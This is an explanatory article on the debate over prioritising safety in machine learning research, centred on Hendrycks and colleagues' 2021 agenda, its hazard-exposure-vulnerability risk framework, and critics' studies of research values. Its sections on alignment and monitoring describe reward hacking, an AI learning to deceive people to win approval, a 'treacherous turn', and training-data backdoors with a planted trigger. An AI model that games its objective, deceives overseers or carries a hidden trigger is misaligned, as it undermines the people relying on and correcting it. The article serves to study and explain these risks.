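# Should safety be a leading priority of machine learning research? The hazard-based case and its critics

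## What is the dispute over safety and capabilities in machine learning research?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by people. An algorithm adjusts a program's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a large body of examples. For many years the field's main problem was getting such systems to work at all. They now work well enough to be used in hospitals, on roads and in military command centres, and researchers disagree about how much of their effort should still go into making the systems more capable and how much should go into keeping them from doing harm.

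In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt (2021) wrote that safety should be a leading priority for machine learning research, as it should be for other powerful technologies. The four worked at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, so the demand came from inside the field. Their opponents have differing views, and some want more attention to harm.

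### What researchers compete on

Most machine learning papers report results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with known answers and a rule for scoring a model's attempts. The best score so far is called the "state of the art". Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) note in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* that some reviewers regard beating it as a noteworthy or even necessary contribution. Speed and scale matter as well as accuracy, and a faster method lets researchers train a larger model, or use more data, on the same hardware.

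A benchmark score is usually an average, so two models with the same score can differ in safety. Suppose two models for a self-driving car each label 990 of 1,000 test images correctly, for a score of 99%. If the first mislabels ten blurred shop signs and the second mislabels ten stop signs, only the second is likely to cause a fatal crash.

"General capabilities" means how well a model does on typical tasks, such as classifying accurately, reasoning, planning or writing code. A completed checklist in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) also includes helpfulness, informativeness and following clear instructions, along with prediction, efficiency, scalability and data compression. By this definition, a company that trains its chatbot to be more helpful is doing capabilities research, even if it calls the work something else.

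The 2021 paper defines "ML safety research" as machine learning research that aims to make the adoption of the technology more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks (long-tail risks come from rare events, some of them very damaging). Almost any useful research would fit the first half of this definition, but Hendrycks and colleagues concentrate on cases where they expect greater capabilities to reduce safety, or where they expect the problem to get harder within the decade. This mostly excludes faults that disappear as models improve.

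The capabilities-oriented view is that research should mainly make models more capable, and that safety will follow by itself, come later or be someone else's responsibility.

### The safety agendas of 2015, 2016 and 2021

The demand of 2021 had two well-known, more modest predecessors. On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, announced an open letter on the direction of AI research. According to Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), its argument was that rapid progress had made it timely to study how to make AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, the president of the field's main professional association and all three founders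 of DeepMind. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), had 11,251 signatures by September 2026.

The letter is short, and its substance lies in a companion article. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, range from labour markets and the liability of carmakers to autonomous weapons and privacy. For computer scientists they set out four kinds of work:

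- verification, or proving that a system meets its formal specification;
- validity, or making sure that a system which meets the specification does not behave badly anyway;
- security against deliberate manipulation;
- control, meaning that people can still correct a system after it has begun to operate.

The article's example of a failure of validity is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. The article also discusses long-term research on systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. It recommends only a modest investment in this research, which it compares to insuring a house against fire.

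A year after the letter, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made the subject look like ordinary machine learning. The paper covered only accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong and illustrated each type with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

If the designer gives a cleaning robot the wrong objective, it may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room (a negative side effect), or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). Even the right objective may be impractical to check often. The robot cannot ask about every stray object, so it has to extrapolate from a few answers about what people still want (the problem of scalable oversight). The learning process can also cause harm when the objective is right.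 A robot that experiments with mopping strategies might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration), and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

Amodei and colleagues deliberately left scenarios about superintelligent machines out of their paper. They thought these scenarios invited imprecise speculation and were not needed for a productive discussion of accidents. They offered a list of problems ready for experiments, and did not ask the field to rank safety above anything else.

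Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that safety "must now become a top priority". Two of the four, Schulman and Steinhardt, had also co-written the 2016 paper, which the new one partly revises. The new paper groups the problems under robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Some of its content reflects changes in the technology. Large models had begun to show abilities that their designers had not foreseen, such as arithmetic in a model with no explicit training in it, and nobody could have listed that in 2016. The paper also adds systemic safety, which concerns the surroundings in which people use a model, including the security of the computers it runs on. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares the two agendas and also finds the later one broader, because it includes monitoring and systemic effects.

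### What influential papers prized

People who call for safety to be made a priority assume that it is not one already. The best evidence for this comes from critics with rather different concerns. Birhane and colleagues took the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, the most prestigious of the long-running machine learning conferences, for the years 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and recorded which properties of the research each sentence presented as desirable. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights, to avoid overlooking them, and added other values as they found them. In all, they labelled over 3,500 sentences and ended with 59 values. They also recorded how each paper justified its project, whether it mentioned possible harm, and who employed and funded its authors.

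| What the coders found | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Performance as a value | 96% |
| Generalization | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| No mention of any societal need | 68% |
| A rigorous link from the project to a societal need | 4% |
| No mention of negative potential | 98% |

Of the two papers that mentioned negative potential, one discussed it and the other only raised the possibility. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Like most of the others, the papers on face-swapping and on identifying people in images did not mention harm. The coding supports the link between speed and scale. Only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency valued needing few resources, and many presented efficiency as a way to scale up. Over the same decade, the share of papers with ties to large technology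 companies more than tripled, to 66%.

Two people independently coded 40% of the papers. They agreed on 87% of single sentences, but their agreement on the values in a whole paper was only moderate after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect). Their agreement on whether a paper mentioned harm was substantial, at 0.79, so the 98% figure is more reliable than the exact share for any one value. The share for performance changed between versions of the study. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) cites 87% from the 2021 preprint, while the published version gives 96%, though performance ranked first in both.

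A subtler problem with using these counts in an argument about safety is that safety papers can prize performance too. Many do, because their authors also have to show that a method beats earlier ones. For example, one of the sentences that Birhane and colleagues print to illustrate performance reports "high robust accuracy", which is accuracy on inputs that an attacker has tampered with. The 2021 paper treats resistance to such attacks as a safety problem. The counts therefore describe how influential authors justified their work, not the share of research that went to safety.

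The sample is also small and old, and Birhane and colleagues chose its papers for their influence rather than to represent the field. No strict replication appears to exist. The closest study is an automated extension by Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand, built word-list classifiers for ten values and ran them over 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. The results for computer vision were largely as expected, with performance, generalizability and novelty prominent. But authors use abstracts to promote their work, and safety is not one of the ten values, although ethics and societal implications are. Birhane and colleagues had also tried automatic labelling and found that it favours values that are easy to spot.

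In *How is the Socio-Demographic Background of Researchers in AI & ML Related...*, Nauta, Karimi and Jaramillo (2025) tried to extend the original labels to every paper from the same conferences and years, assuming that papers with similar reference lists share values. Human checks showed that this assumption does not hold reliably.

More papers presumably mention harm today than in 2019. The NeurIPS checklist, which *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reprints, now includes a question on whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. Authors may answer that it does not apply if they explain why, and according to the guidance, many papers will be foundational work with no particular application. The checklist does not show whether the question has led authors to choose different projects.

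### A default of practice and four positions

Few researchers defend a pure capabilities-oriented view in print. Birhane and colleagues similarly observe that hardly anyone explicitly argues that machine learning is neutral. Instead, they find people giving reasons for leaving the matter to others: long-term effects are too hard to predict, social effects lie outside a researcher's expertise, and impact statements are mere bureaucracy.

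It is better, then, to speak of a default of practice. Reviewers reward higher scores, authors write for reviewers, and the next authors have to compare themselves on the same benchmarks. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* describes a feedback loop of this sort. The loop needs no one who believes that safety is unimportant. By the same token, pointing to the loop does not refute anybody, since a habit may turn out to have good reasons behind it. Four positions could supply such reasons:

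- Safety work is premature. The systems that would be dangerous do not exist yet, and researchers cannot usefully study them before they do.
- Capability brings safety. Many failures are plain incompetence, and better models will commit fewer of them.
- The benefits of capability outweigh the risks. Delay has victims too, for instance patients who would have lived with better medicine.
- The two kinds of research cannot be separated. Work on one so often advances the other that a call to favour safety has no clear meaning.

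People often treat these arguments as one, but they have different implications. Someone who calls safety work premature expects it to be needed eventually, whereas someone who thinks that capability brings safety may never see a need for a separate effort. The argument about benefits accepts that the risks are real but depends on how large they are. Supporters of safety research accept much of the claim that safety and capabilities cannot be separated, which is not in itself a case for capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which is about reducing the most extreme risks, gives examples of safety research that advanced capabilities and of capabilities research that improved safety, and concludes that safety researchers should report their work's effects on both.

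A further group of critics fits none of the four. They prioritise harms that deployed systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuses. They reject the priority that the 2021 paper gives to long-term and long-tail risks, but they don't want capabilities to advance faster either. Birhane and colleagues are close to this group. They object to averaged accuracy because it can deprioritise people who are underrepresented in the data, and they argue that the field's leading values, as researchers now apply them, concentrate power in those who already have it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) makes a narrower criticism, matching three of the five problems from 2016 with real cases and looking for aspects of each case that the technical framework does not adequately address.

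The two sides are familiar with each other's work. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the preprint of the Birhane study among writings on policy and governance, which they consider integral to safe deployment. They also strongly support research on privacy, fairness and ethics, but leave it out of their own agenda.

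## How does the hazard framework work?

The four areas of the 2021 agenda correspond to the parts of a risk. Hendrycks and colleagues explained this only in a footnote to their appendix, with a wet floor as the example. A year later, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika wrote it as an equation. They took its terms from safety engineering because dozens of industries had already used them to run dangerous systems.

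### The parts of a risk

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Exposure is how much people, property or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily that contact damages them. Risk is the harm to expect from the hazard, given the exposure and vulnerability. A wet floor in a locked room is a hazard, but it poses hardly any risk because nobody walks on it.

In the footnote, a fan lowers the risk by drying the wet floor sooner, which corresponds to systemic safety. A warning sign lowers it by keeping people away, which corresponds to monitoring. Robustness corresponds to the lower physical vulnerability of young adults, who face less risk than the elderly. The footnote has no example for alignment, but a floor that stays rough when wet would fit, because the floor itself would be less dangerous.

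The equation of 2022 reads:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here covers both severity and prevalence. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation notional and say that "×" merely indicates interaction, meaning that the effect of each part depends on the others. They don't claim that anyone can measure the three quantities and multiply them. For example, the managers of a chemical plant can reduce risk by switching to less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building far from towns (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability). How much the clothing helps depends on how dangerous the chemicals are.

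*Summary of ML Safety Course* uses flu as an example. The hazard is the prevalence and severity of the virus, exposure is how often someone meets likely carriers, and old age or poor health makes a person more vulnerable. A shorter equation multiplies the probability of an accident by its severity, and *Risk Decomposition*, from Hendrycks's textbook, applies it to car crashes on icy roads. The shorter equation is correct but of little use to a road authority. The longer version separates the ice (hazard), the amount of driving on it (exposure) and the fragility of the cars (vulnerability), which different people are responsible for.

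The equation covers one hazard at a time. To combine several, Hendrycks and Mazeika weight each hazard's risk by the hazard's probability to get an expected risk. Anyone who does this with real numbers has to avoid counting frequency twice, because "hazard" already includes prevalence.

They also extend the equation to cover what happens after an accident:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to Cope

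When an attacker makes a company's files unusable, the company loses a day's work if it has a backup from the night before, but may lose everything if it has none. The attack, the company's exposure to it and the weakness in its defences are the same in both cases.

An inherent hazard is part of the system itself, like the chemicals in the plant or a faulty objective in a model. A systemic hazard comes from the surrounding organisation or society, for example from managers who reward speed and ignore warnings. Burglars, hackers and other hazards that intend to exploit a vulnerability are called threats.

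### Four areas and twelve problems

The 2021 paper divides its four areas into twelve problems.

| Area | What it lowers | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Vulnerability | Black swans and tail risks; adversarial robustness |
| Monitoring | Exposure | Anomaly detection; representative outputs; hidden functionality |
| Alignment | Inherent hazards | Value learning; translating values into action; proxy gaming; value clarification; unintended consequences |
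| Systemic safety | Systemic hazards | ML for cybersecurity; informed decision-making |

The last row follows the 2021 footnote. In the 2022 version, systemic safety lowers all three parts of the risk, which seems more accurate. For instance, better computer security makes a company less vulnerable to thieves without reducing the number of thieves.

**Robustness.** Even a stop sign has many rare forms. Most stand upright at a junction, but some are tilted, half hidden by a branch or displayed on an LED panel, and a driver should ignore the ones printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. The data from ordinary driving contains thousands of upright signs and no examples of many other forms. A model's mistakes on rare forms barely change its average score, so training does little to correct them. Collecting more of the same data helps slowly, because most of the new signs are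 upright too. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest simulated data, tests made of extreme cases, and models that can adapt once they are in use.

Automated systems can also cause rare events. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading programs overreacted to unusual market movements, and their trades fed back into the market. About a trillion dollars of stock value disappeared within minutes. The paper also warns of "competent errors", in which a system carries out the wrong task well. For example, a digital assistant may competently buy a plane ticket with a credit card, but to the wrong city.

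An adversary looks for failures deliberately. Someone with full access to an image classifier can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the model's answer, then shift every pixel in the direction that favours a wrong one. Each shift is too small to see, but together they can change the label. Most researchers in 2021 studied attacks of this kind, with a strict mathematical limit on the size of the change. Hendrycks and colleagues thought this too narrow. The author of a malicious program doesn't care whether it resembles a harmless one, as long as the detector misses it, and a person uploading a copyrighted picture can rotate it to avoid detection. Real attackers also often have less access. If they can only submit inputs and see the answers, limiting their attempts may stop them. A car with several cameras can also compare the images, since an attack on one view may not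 match the others.

**Monitoring.** An image classifier has a fixed list of categories and will put any image into one of them. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021) shows a picture that belongs to none of a model's categories but that the model classifies with high confidence. An anomaly detector scores each input by how much it differs from familiar data. If the score passes a threshold, the detector alerts a person or triggers a fail-safe, such as making a car slow down and pull over. This lowers exposure in the sense that the model no longer acts alone on the strange input, although the input still occurs and the model is no better at handling it.

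The threshold is hard to choose because a strict detector misses hazards, while a sensitive one raises so many false alarms that operators stop paying attention, a problem hospital staff know as alarm fatigue. Calibration, which belongs under representative outputs, helps people judge when to overrule a model. If a model is well calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days for which the model gives a 70% chance of rain.

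Backdoors are harder to notice because an attacker plants them during training. Suppose he adds photographs of various people wearing an unusual pair of glasses to the training data of a door-entry system, all labelled as one employee. The model learns to connect the glasses with that employee. It still recognises people without the glasses correctly, so it passes the usual tests, in which nobody wears them. The attacker then puts on the glasses and walks in. Since many products build on a single large model, one backdoor can spread to all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that researchers hide backdoors in models to test whether detection methods catch them.

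**Alignment.** Designers can rarely express what they want as a number, so they give the system a measurable proxy. The cleaning robot of 2016 exploits its proxy, the amount of mess it can see, by switching off its own vision. In a boat-racing game, a learning program got a high score while driving in the wrong direction, catching fire and hitting other boats, without finishing the race. The score had matched the designers' purpose in ordinary play, but the program searched for whatever scored highest, and that kind of search tends to find cases where the two differ.

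The same thing can happen when the proxy is a learned model, such as one that predicts which answers people will approve of. A second system that tries to maximise this prediction can do so by exploiting the model's errors, much as an attacker exploits those of an image classifier. It may learn to deceive people as an easy way to win their approval. Work on proxy gaming therefore depends partly on robustness and monitoring, but it aims to remove danger from the system's own objective.

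Another alignment problem is value learning, or finding better measures of things like wellbeing, which clicks and viewing time capture badly. A model won't automatically act on the values it has learned, and people may revise their own values as new ethical questions come up. Research on unintended consequences includes work on systems that prefer actions they can undo.

**Systemic safety.** Even a well-aligned model runs on ordinary computers, and someone who breaks into them may be able to take control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that attackers may also have strong incentives to steal models. They proposed using machine learning to recognise intruders, find flaws in code and eventually repair them. They advised researchers to choose clearly defensive techniques, because they expected attack and defence to become less symmetrical. In 2021 they still described the severity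 of automated cyberattacks as speculative.

Informed decision-making concerns the choices leaders make. Nuclear weapons were reliable during the Cold War, but misunderstandings between governments caused several close calls. Hendrycks and colleagues propose giving leaders forecasting tools, which researchers could test on past events using only information available beforehand. They warn that a convincing forecast could encourage people to take more risks.

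### A worked example

Suppose a group of hospitals uses a model to sort 10,000 scans a day. All the figures in this example are invented. Of the scans, 0.5% are unusual enough to confuse the model, which makes 50. The anomaly detector fails to flag 40% of these, so the model handles 20 of them alone, and 20% of those end in harm to a patient. Doctors deal safely with everything that the detector flags. The number of patients harmed each day is

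10,000 × 0.005 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 4.

The unusual scans are the hazard, the share of them that goes unflagged is the exposure, and the share of unflagged scans that lead to harm is the vulnerability. If a better detector misses only 20% of the unusual scans, exposure halves and harms fall to 2 a day. If the hospitals then retrain the model so that only 10% of the unflagged scans lead to harm, harms fall to 1 a day.

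The second improvement alone would also have cut the figure from 4 to 2. Multiplying is attractive because the order of the improvements does not matter, and each keeps its full proportional effect whatever else the hospitals do.

In practice, halving exposure seldom halves the harm. Suppose ten of the 20 unflagged scans are only slightly odd and lead to harm 5% of the time, while the other ten are very odd and lead to harm 35% of the time. The total is still 0.5 + 3.5 = 4 harms a day. If the improved detector catches the ten slightly odd scans, exposure halves as before, but harms fall only to 3.5 a day, whereas if it catches the ten very odd ones, they fall to 0.5. Estimating the reduction in harm therefore requires knowing which scans the detector catches as well as how many. There is some reason to expect the smaller reduction, since the detector and the model may have learned from the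 same scans and have the same gaps.

Improving one part can also make another part worse. Suppose the hospitals catch those ten extra scans by lowering the detector's threshold, which raises the false alarm rate on ordinary scans from 2% to 10%. With 9,950 ordinary scans a day, false alarms rise from 199 to 995. The share of alarms that are real falls from 30 of 229, or about one in eight, to 40 of 1,035, or about one in 26. Tired doctors may start to dismiss alarms, which would put the flagged scans at risk too.

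An adversary can make even the first factor, the hazard, unstable. A fraudster who discovers that a certain kind of altered scan gets past the system will send more of them, so the hazard grows because the vulnerability exists. This is consistent with Hendrycks and Mazeika, who claimed only that the parts interact, but it means that nobody should use the equation to make a forecast without first checking how they interact.

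### Layers of defence

Defence in depth means placing several different safeguards between a hazard and the harm, so that one can stop what another lets through. The usual illustration is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only if the holes line up. Hendrycks and colleagues draw their four areas as slices in a figure they call highly simplified. They conclude that safety needs work on all four, because an aligned model may still pursue the wrong goal in some situations or run on hacked software.

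Redundancy is a related idea, but it uses similar components, such as a second engine. It suits parts that wear out at different times, but not ten copies of the same image classifier, which will all misread the same stop sign.

The idea has spread beyond the 2021 paper. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) refers to the Swiss cheese model and advises against relying on any single line of defence. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts defence in depth with a "unitary model", in which researchers look for one extremely dependable technique, and argues that no existing technique is dependable enough. It draws a comparison with nuclear power, where operators need reliable plants but also surveillance and emergency plans in case of failure.

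How much a second layer adds depends on whether the layers fail together. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 times and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times. If the second fails in half of the cases that defeat the first, both fail together once in 200 times. If both have the same weakness, they fail together once in 100 times, so the second adds no protection and may create a false sense of security.

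The four areas of machine learning safety are interconnected, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out. They count on anomaly detection to spot proxy gaming, suspicious network activity and unexpected events that call for a fail-safe. That is a good reason to study anomaly detection, but it also means that a blind spot in a detector could weaken all three protections at once.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that the Swiss cheese model assumes failures are random when risk depends on how the parts of a system fit together. It recommends putting defences where this structure makes them most useful, and preferably designing the system so that the hazard never arises. For example, a chemical plant that doesn't store a poison doesn't need alarms to detect leaks of it. In the equation's terms, this is an argument for working on the hazard before exposure and vulnerability.

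### Nines of reliability

Percentages are a poor way to compare very reliable systems, because 99.9% and 99.99% look almost the same. Hendrycks and Mazeika use a measure that they take from the mathematician Terence Tao. If something succeeds with probability p, it has k nines of reliability, where

k = −log₁₀(1 − p).

The quantity 1 − p is the probability of failure. Each tenfold reduction in failures adds one nine.

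| Probability of success | Nines (k) | Failures in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 10 |
| 99.96% | 3.4 | 4 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1 |

The imaginary hospitals started with 4 harms in 10,000 scans, or 3.4 nines. Halving the failures always adds about 0.3 nines, so their two improvements brought them to 3.7 and then to 4. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% removes nine failures out of ten, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.9%, though the first gain looks ten times as large on a benchmark that reports accuracy.

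The measure needs a unit, such as a scan, a journey or a year. At four nines per scan and 10,000 scans a day, the hospitals should expect one harmed patient a day on average. They would need six nines to reduce that to about one every hundred days.

Many nines are also hard to demonstrate. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000, which is 3.5 nines. Showing four nines takes about 30,000 flawless tests. These results hold only if the tests resemble the cases the model will meet in use, and we cannot assume that for rare events or inventive attackers.

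### Five kinds of hazard

Hendrycks and Mazeika hold that no real system reaches total reliability, because of adversaries, long tails, emergence and unknown unknowns. These are four of the five "abstract hazards" in the appendix of the 2021 paper. The hazards are abstract in that they describe how a danger behaves or how much people know about it, without specifying the danger. For each hazard, Hendrycks and colleagues marked which of their twelve problems directly address it by reducing exposure or vulnerability.

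| Abstract hazard | Meaning | Problems that help, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Known unknowns | Hazards that people have identified but understand incompletely | 11 |
| Unknown unknowns | Hazards that nobody has identified | 8 |
| Emergence | Hazards that appear only when a system grows or its parts combine | 6 |
| Long tails | Unusual or extreme events | 5 |
| Adversaries and deception | People, systems or forces that attack, subvert or deceive | 6 |

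The five kinds of hazard overlap, and a hazard can move from one kind to another. A new ability in a larger model is an unknown unknown until somebody notices it, and then it may be a known unknown. The stock market crash of 1987 was a long-tail event that was a known unknown to the few people who had seen it coming and an unknown unknown to almost everyone else. The list is not complete. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention political turbulence, which their work on systemic safety addresses, and feedback loops, which can generate long tails.

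Anomaly detection is the only problem marked for all five hazards, while value learning is marked only for known unknowns. The marks are four researchers' judgements, not measurements, and the paper warns that they may change. For example, future attackers might strike during a rare event, in which case robustness to rare events would also help against attackers. The table is also slightly inconsistent with the paper's account of alignment. The marks stand for reduced exposure or vulnerability, but the paper describes alignment as making the system itself less hazardous, so the measure does not suit the five alignment problems very well.

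A companion table sorts the problems by what is at risk. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted its four categories from a risk framework of the US Department of Defense:

- the reliability of a single machine learning system (9 of the 12 problems help);
- the ability of an organisation to operate such a system safely (8);
- the ability of institutions and society to act in an informed and prudent way (5);
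- the ability of future systems, organisations and institutions to meet later challenges (all 12).

Proxy gaming, for instance, has marks for single systems and for the future, but none for organisations. Every problem with a mark for the future also has at least one for the near term. The paper uses this to support its claim that the agenda is useful now as well as later, but the marks are again the researchers' own estimates.

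### Unknown hazards and permanent losses

When a risk assessor adds up the expected harm from every hazard on a list, any unidentified hazard counts as zero. If the other estimates are right, the total is too low, and nobody can tell by how much. A calculated failure rate of one in a billion deserves suspicion for the same reason, because the chance that the calculation overlooks something is usually far greater than that.

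People can protect themselves against dangers they have not identified. A seat belt helps in accidents its designers never imagined, and an anomaly detector can flag an input because it is unusual. Hendrycks, in *Safety Engineering*, describes black swans as essentially unpredictable but still looks for strategies to reduce the risk from them. In such cases the equation is a useful reminder that people can reduce exposure and vulnerability even when the hazard is unknown. They cannot use it to estimate how much a measure reduces risk without knowing what the measure protects against.

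Permanent losses cause a different problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that if people lose control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope may be zero. They also set it at zero for existential risks, because these by definition could permanently curtail humanity's potential, and conclude that such risks are infinite. But division by zero is undefined. Even if one accepts infinity as the answer, every possible existential catastrophe gets the same score, whether its probability is one in ten or one in a billion, and making one a thousand times less likely does not change its score. The extended equation therefore cannot help anyone choose between two such dangers, though it is still a sound warning that nobody can learn from a mistake that happens only once.

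Nines of reliability work better here because they compare probabilities and leave aside the size of the loss. Most systems can be reliable enough, but Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that this is not true for existential risks, where each additional nine keeps its value. They assume that a catastrophe is equally likely at every moment, which they admit is simplistic. Under that assumption, humanity would survive for an average of 100 years at an annual probability of 1%, 1,000 years at 0.1%, and 10,000 years at 0.01%.

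But whether returns diminish depends on the measure. On the same assumption, the chance of surviving the next century is about 37% at the first rate, 90% at the second and 99% at the third. The first extra nine adds 53 percentage points and the next only 9. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today and their children will focus on this chance, while the average lifetime matters more to someone who cares about the whole future of humanity.

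In either case, the calculation needs a starting figure. Engineers can count failed scans or crashed cars, but there are no past existential catastrophes from AI to count. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite some estimates that put the risk over the next hundred years at a single-digit percentage. A 5% risk would give the century 1.3 nines, but the reliability of that result depends on the judgement used to estimate the 5%.

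## Why speak of hazards, and is the term used well?

Researchers could work on all twelve problems without using the word "hazard". In 2016 Amodei and colleagues described much of the same work as preventing accidents. The choice of word matters because an accident is an event, and people who want to prevent one look for whatever would cause it. A hazard can exist for years without hurting anybody, so people who call something a hazard have a reason to deal with it before it leads to an accident.

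### What the framing was meant to do

Hendrycks and Mazeika complain in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that the literature on existential risk from AI tends to rely on "inchoate hazard analysis". Researchers were already reasoning about dangers and safeguards, in other words, but without the methods that other industries had developed. The risk equation was only one of the methods that the two wanted to import. They also list principles for designing dangerous systems, among them:

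- Least privilege: an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. A program that books flights doesn't need access to the payroll.
- Separation of duties: no agent can control or misuse the system alone. The program that prepares a payment can't also approve it.
- Loose coupling: there is enough slack between components that one failure doesn't immediately cause the next, and operators have time to react.

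These principles help against unforeseen mistakes, and a company can apply them to a program whose inner workings it does not understand.

Other techniques may transfer less well. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves noted in the 2021 paper that safety methods for electromechanical hardware had not carried over to software. They expected software methods to have the same problem with machine learning, where the rules are numbers that nobody wrote and an error can't be traced to a single line of code. An engineer can't check a billion learned numbers as simply as a brake cable. The imported concepts are therefore probably most useful for what surrounds a model, such as permissions and approvals, and least useful for the model itself.

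The word also covers both near and distant dangers. A half-hidden stop sign is a hazard today. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the same vocabulary to eight speculative dangers, including enfeeblement (people forget how to do what they have delegated to machines), value lock-in (technology makes one group's values permanent) and power-seeking by AI systems. They suggest that anomaly detection can help with misuse now and possibly with deceptive systems later. People who disagree about the distant dangers can therefore work on the same problem, though they still have to decide how to divide their time.

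The framing is also supposed to account for indirect causes. Older methods of analysis trace an accident through a chain of events to a "root cause". Hendrycks and Mazeika object that real systems have feedback loops and multiple causes, and they prefer to ask how various factors contributed. Their examples include an organisation's safety culture, the cost of safety features, the safety team's resources and the pressure to be productive. Suppose a researcher makes a monitoring tool ten times cheaper to run. She has not prevented any particular failure, but more companies may install the tool. A rule that every project must show a direct link to a failure would exclude her work.

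Almost any project contributes indirectly to safety in some way. A chip designer, for example, could argue that faster chips also make monitoring cheaper. Without some way to compare indirect benefits with indirect harms, people can use the framing to justify a great deal of research that its inventors would not call safety research.

### The intended audience

These reasons are about how to understand risk, but Hendrycks also had reasons that were about persuading people. In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest for people interested in AI alignment, he described the paper as an attempt to make the case for safety to the broader machine learning community. His summary appeared in *Concrete ML safety problems and their relevance to x-risk* (existential risk), along with a commentary that was much franker than the paper.

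Hendrycks wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that the problems needed thousands of researchers, far more than the effective altruism movement could supply. (Effective altruists try to do the most good they can, and many of them worry about AI.) He thought that research agendas devoted only to AGI (artificial general intelligence) would never attract enough people, because most academics and many researchers in industry would dismiss them. He and his three co-authors therefore avoided the term "AGI". They left existential risks implicit, hinted at them or wrote "permanent catastrophe" instead. Hendrycks wanted to win researchers over with interesting problems and to make safety work prestigious, and he had little faith in philosophical arguments about alignment. He also told the alignment community to stop sneering at people who worked on useful problems such as adversarial attacks.

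The audience influenced the paper's content as well as its vocabulary. Much earlier safety research dealt with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Hendrycks thought that an existential catastrophe would probably require a system that can plan a series of actions, the kind studied in reinforcement learning. But most researchers worked on text and images, and he believed they could often study the relevant problems better there. To explain how a system might come to pursue goals that nobody gave it, the four used a principle from systems theory, that the goals of a system's parts tend to displace the goal of the whole. They chose this explanation because they expected it to convince more readers.

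For each problem, the commentary gives a reason related to existential risk. Some of these reasons differ considerably from what readers of the paper found.

| Problem | Main reason in the paper | Reason in the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Rare events | Cars misread unusual stop signs; trading programs overreact | A powerful system thrown off course could start pursuing the wrong goal |
| Anomaly detection | Operators need warnings of failures and misuse | It could reveal rogue or deceptive AI systems and engineered microbes |
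| Honest outputs | People need to know when to trust a model | Honesty helps prevent a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough not to |
| Value clarification | New technology raises ethical questions | Humanity could make a moral mistake permanent and spread it across the cosmos |
| Cybersecurity | Attackers could take control of models or damage power grids | Theft could spread advanced models, which may be worse than spreading nuclear weapons |

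The claims in both columns can be true. But Hendrycks based his view of what mainstream researchers would tolerate on his own experience of the field, and cited no survey. The commentary is also his alone, so it shows what he hoped to achieve but is weaker evidence of what motivated Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt.

### How the wording changed

Hendrycks and colleagues posted five versions of the paper between 28 September 2021 and 16 June 2022. The hazard vocabulary was incomplete at first, and the last version dropped some of it.

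| Version | Alignment | Fourth area |
|---|---|---|
| First, September 2021 | "steering ML systems" | "External Safety" |
| Fourth, April 2022 | "reducing inherent model hazards" | "Systemic Safety" |
| Fifth, June 2022 | "steering ML systems" | "Systemic Safety" |

The abstract on the paper's listing page still describes alignment as reducing inherent model hazards, while the abstract in the final PDF describes it as steering.

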